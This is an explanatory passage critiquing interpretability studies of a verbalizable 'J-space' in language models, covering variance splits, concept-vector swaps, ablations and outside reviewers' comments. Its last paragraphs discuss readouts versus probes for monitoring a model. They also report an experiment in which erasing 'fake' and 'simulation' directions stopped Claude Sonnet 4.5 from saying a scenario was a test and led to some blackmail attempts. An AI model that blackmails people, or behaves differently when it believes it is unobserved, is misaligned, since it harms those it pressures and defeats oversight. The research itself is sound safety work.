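| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |

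Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the leading part averaged 4.0 dimensions for the questions and 13.6 for the stories. Neither the leading part nor the far part grew with the width of the hidden state. Guda concludes that models' predictions pass through a narrow interface made up of the first three parts, and that its size depends on the prompts rather than on the model.

But the ratios describe how a particular set of prompts differs, not how much a hidden state can contain. Apart from differences in wording, 14 questions can differ in at most 13 independent directions, however wide the model is. A larger and more varied set of prompts might well give much higher ratios.

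It is also doubtful that the leading and second parts are especially close to the prediction. Both are orthogonal to the predicted word's vector by construction, and Guda chooses their directions by variance, not by their effect on the logits. Removing one direction out of thousands usually has little effect on which of the others vary most. Guda found average angles of 84 to 87 degrees between the predicted word's vector and the main directions of variance, but angles this large are common by chance in thousands of dimensions. Guda also didn't test whether using the runner-up word's vector or a random direction would give the same results.

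The interventions do show that the far part matters. Early in the network, Guda shuffled the far part's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, which preserves its length. This changed the next-word prediction by a KL divergence of 2.8 on average, compared with 0.05 for randomly rotating the leading part. Much of this difference arises because the far part contains nearly all the dimensions. Halving the far part's length without changing its direction also changed the prediction by only 0.05.

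The leading part's role was clearer when Guda rotated it at every step of text generation, at a layer about 70% of the way through the network. This changed the first generated token in 64% of cases, and 42% of the outputs became a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. Rotating the second part changed the first token in 28% of cases and mostly led to different content of the same kind. Random rotations of the same size as the leading part had less effect than either.

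### Splitting a concept vector

Gurnee and colleagues split hidden states differently, into a part made of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. With so many vectors to choose from, a good fit can partly be due to chance. If gpt-oss-20b's 201,088 J-lens vectors pointed in random directions, the best 25 would still account for over a tenth of the squared length of a random hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract the variance that an equally large set of random directions explains, and the 10% limit applies to the excess.

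They also split the vectors of individual concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. To get each concept's vector, they recorded Claude's hidden state just before it responded to a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part was an approximation of this vector by a non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors. It contained a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's squared length.

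To compare the J-space part of a concept vector with the remainder, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped either only the J-space parts of the concept vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" or only the remainders, much as one can swap the J-lens vectors for the two words. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers.

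A second experiment used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before giving a fact about it. The concept vectors came from other prompts that imply the same intermediate concept. Their J-space part, now made of 25 J-lens vectors, contained about 10–15% of their squared length. A swap counted as a success here only if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new concept.

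| What was swapped | Naming an item | Questions with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space parts | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of how the remainder affects the answer. Later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space, changing the answer. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The remaining effect mostly disappeared, so most of the remainder's influence on these answers seems to pass through the J-space.

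The second experiment tests this more convincingly. In the first, the concept is also the answer, and the J-lens vectors of the last layers are nearly the same as the unembedding vectors. If the clamping extends to those layers, it stops the model from naming the new item, whatever route the information took. In the second, clamping "China" doesn't directly prevent the model from naming China's capital.

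In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues also scaled all changes to the same length. The J-space part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, so the scaling makes it much longer relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% are therefore the effects of the two directions at equal strength, not their contributions in an ordinary hidden state.

### What works without the J-space

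Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of middle layers. They kept the directions for words already among the model's ten most probable outputs, so the test would affect reasoning more than the choice of the next word. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. Claude also became much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets, and scored well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

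But the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. In one experiment, Claude read a passage with lines of a certain length. When it continued the passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but almost no number words appeared in the J-lens readouts. When it was asked for the line length, number words did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect the line breaks. Claude must represent the length in some form to place the breaks, but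 apparently not along the directions for number words.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a question about a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This is weaker evidence that the language is also represented outside the J-space, because the researchers made the swap only while Claude was reading the question, so it could still get the language from the unmodified passage.

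### What does 10% of the variance mean?

The share of variance along a direction depends on the coordinates. If a hidden state is (1, 3), the first coordinate has 10% of the squared length. We can divide the second coordinate by 3 and multiply the weights applied to it by 3 without changing the computation. The hidden state is then (1, 1), and the share is 50%. RMSNorm rules out this change within a given network once its gains are merged into the neighbouring weights. As with angles, though, the share can still differ between networks that make the same predictions.

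More importantly, variance doesn't measure how strongly the rest of the network responds to a component. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. As a rough illustration, suppose a component has 6% of the hidden state's squared length and the MLP amplifies it ten times as much as the rest. If the effects add up, the component accounts for 86% of the squared length of the MLP's output.

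Whitening the hidden states gives another measure. Gurnee and colleagues explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's whitened hidden states, using a related method that finds directions for whole phrases. The model and the vectors are different, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 10% and 31% comes from whitening. Still, we can't treat 10% as the proportion of Claude's information that it can put into words.

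The remainder is the part of the hidden state outside the J-space, which a short list of words doesn't describe well, but it can still affect word scores. In the earlier-layer example, the J-lens vectors are (1, 1) for "queen", (1, 2) for "roi" and (2, 3) for "reine", and the hidden state after "Vive la" is (−1, 2). If the J-space allows only one vector at a time, its closest point to the hidden state is (0.6, 1.2), along the vector for "roi". This leaves a remainder of (−1.6, 0.8), which has 64% of the hidden state's squared length. The remainder doesn't change the score of "roi", but it lowers those of "queen" and "reine" by 0.8 each.

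### What the outside reviewers said

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that the J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so it isn't a separate group of neurons. They also suspect that the estimate of about 25 active J-lens vectors overstates the number of ideas, because several words can describe the same object or scene.

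A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this. While Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens readouts across all the middle layers contained only about six of the words it had already read at any one time, and the readouts at a single layer contained one or two. When the list contained 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts after Claude had read the first few, including ones it hadn't read yet. The readouts seem to have represented the category "animal" through many of its members.

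Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise the opposite concern. A model may have a single representation for "sheepdog", or for a dog as the one performing an action, but the J-lens can only use tokens in the vocabulary, so it may miss part of what the model can report and reason with. If so, such content makes up a larger share than the J-space does, and some of the 28% success rate for remainders could come from concepts without a token of their own.

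Butlin and his co-authors also note that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on future output, so we should expect these directions to have large effects inside the network. This makes the strong amplification by the MLPs less surprising. The selection method doesn't fully explain the experiments with unstated steps, where the intermediate concept never appears in the output, and Butlin and his co-authors don't consider the findings trivial. But it would be fairer to compare the J-lens vectors with other directions chosen for their large effect on the output, rather than with random ones.

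### Reading and erasing concepts

A concept missing from the J-lens readout may still be present in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with linear probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, after removing the J-space part from each probe. Text that had the property raised the probe's score by three to six standard deviations, but for some properties the corresponding word was far down the J-lens ranking. Past-tense sentences, for example, strongly activated the tense probe, but "past" did not rank near the top.

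Asking Claude to imagine the property had the opposite effect. When Claude read JavaScript and was told to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose in the J-lens readout, but the output of the probe for Python code hardly changed. So the readout can include a concept that isn't a property of the text, and it can miss a property that a probe detects. This difference matters when choosing between a readout and a probe to monitor a model.

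The same applies to erasure. Removing the J-lens vector for "past" wouldn't remove what the tense probe detects, and a model could still use that information to choose verb forms. Later layers can also write a concept back into the J-space after it is removed, as the clamping experiment suggests, so an erasure at one layer needs to be checked at later layers.

Guda observed a similar recovery after rotating the leading part of the hidden state once, early in the network, by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, this part was within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. Guda describes this as repair, but the later layers may instead have added so much that the early change became negligible.

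Erasing word directions can still change behaviour considerably. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" in a test scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail. The share of responses in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The removed directions clearly contributed to both results, but Claude may have continued to represent the scenario as artificial without saying so. A probe trained on real and staged scenarios, applied to the full hidden state after the removal, would test this better than Claude's responses do.
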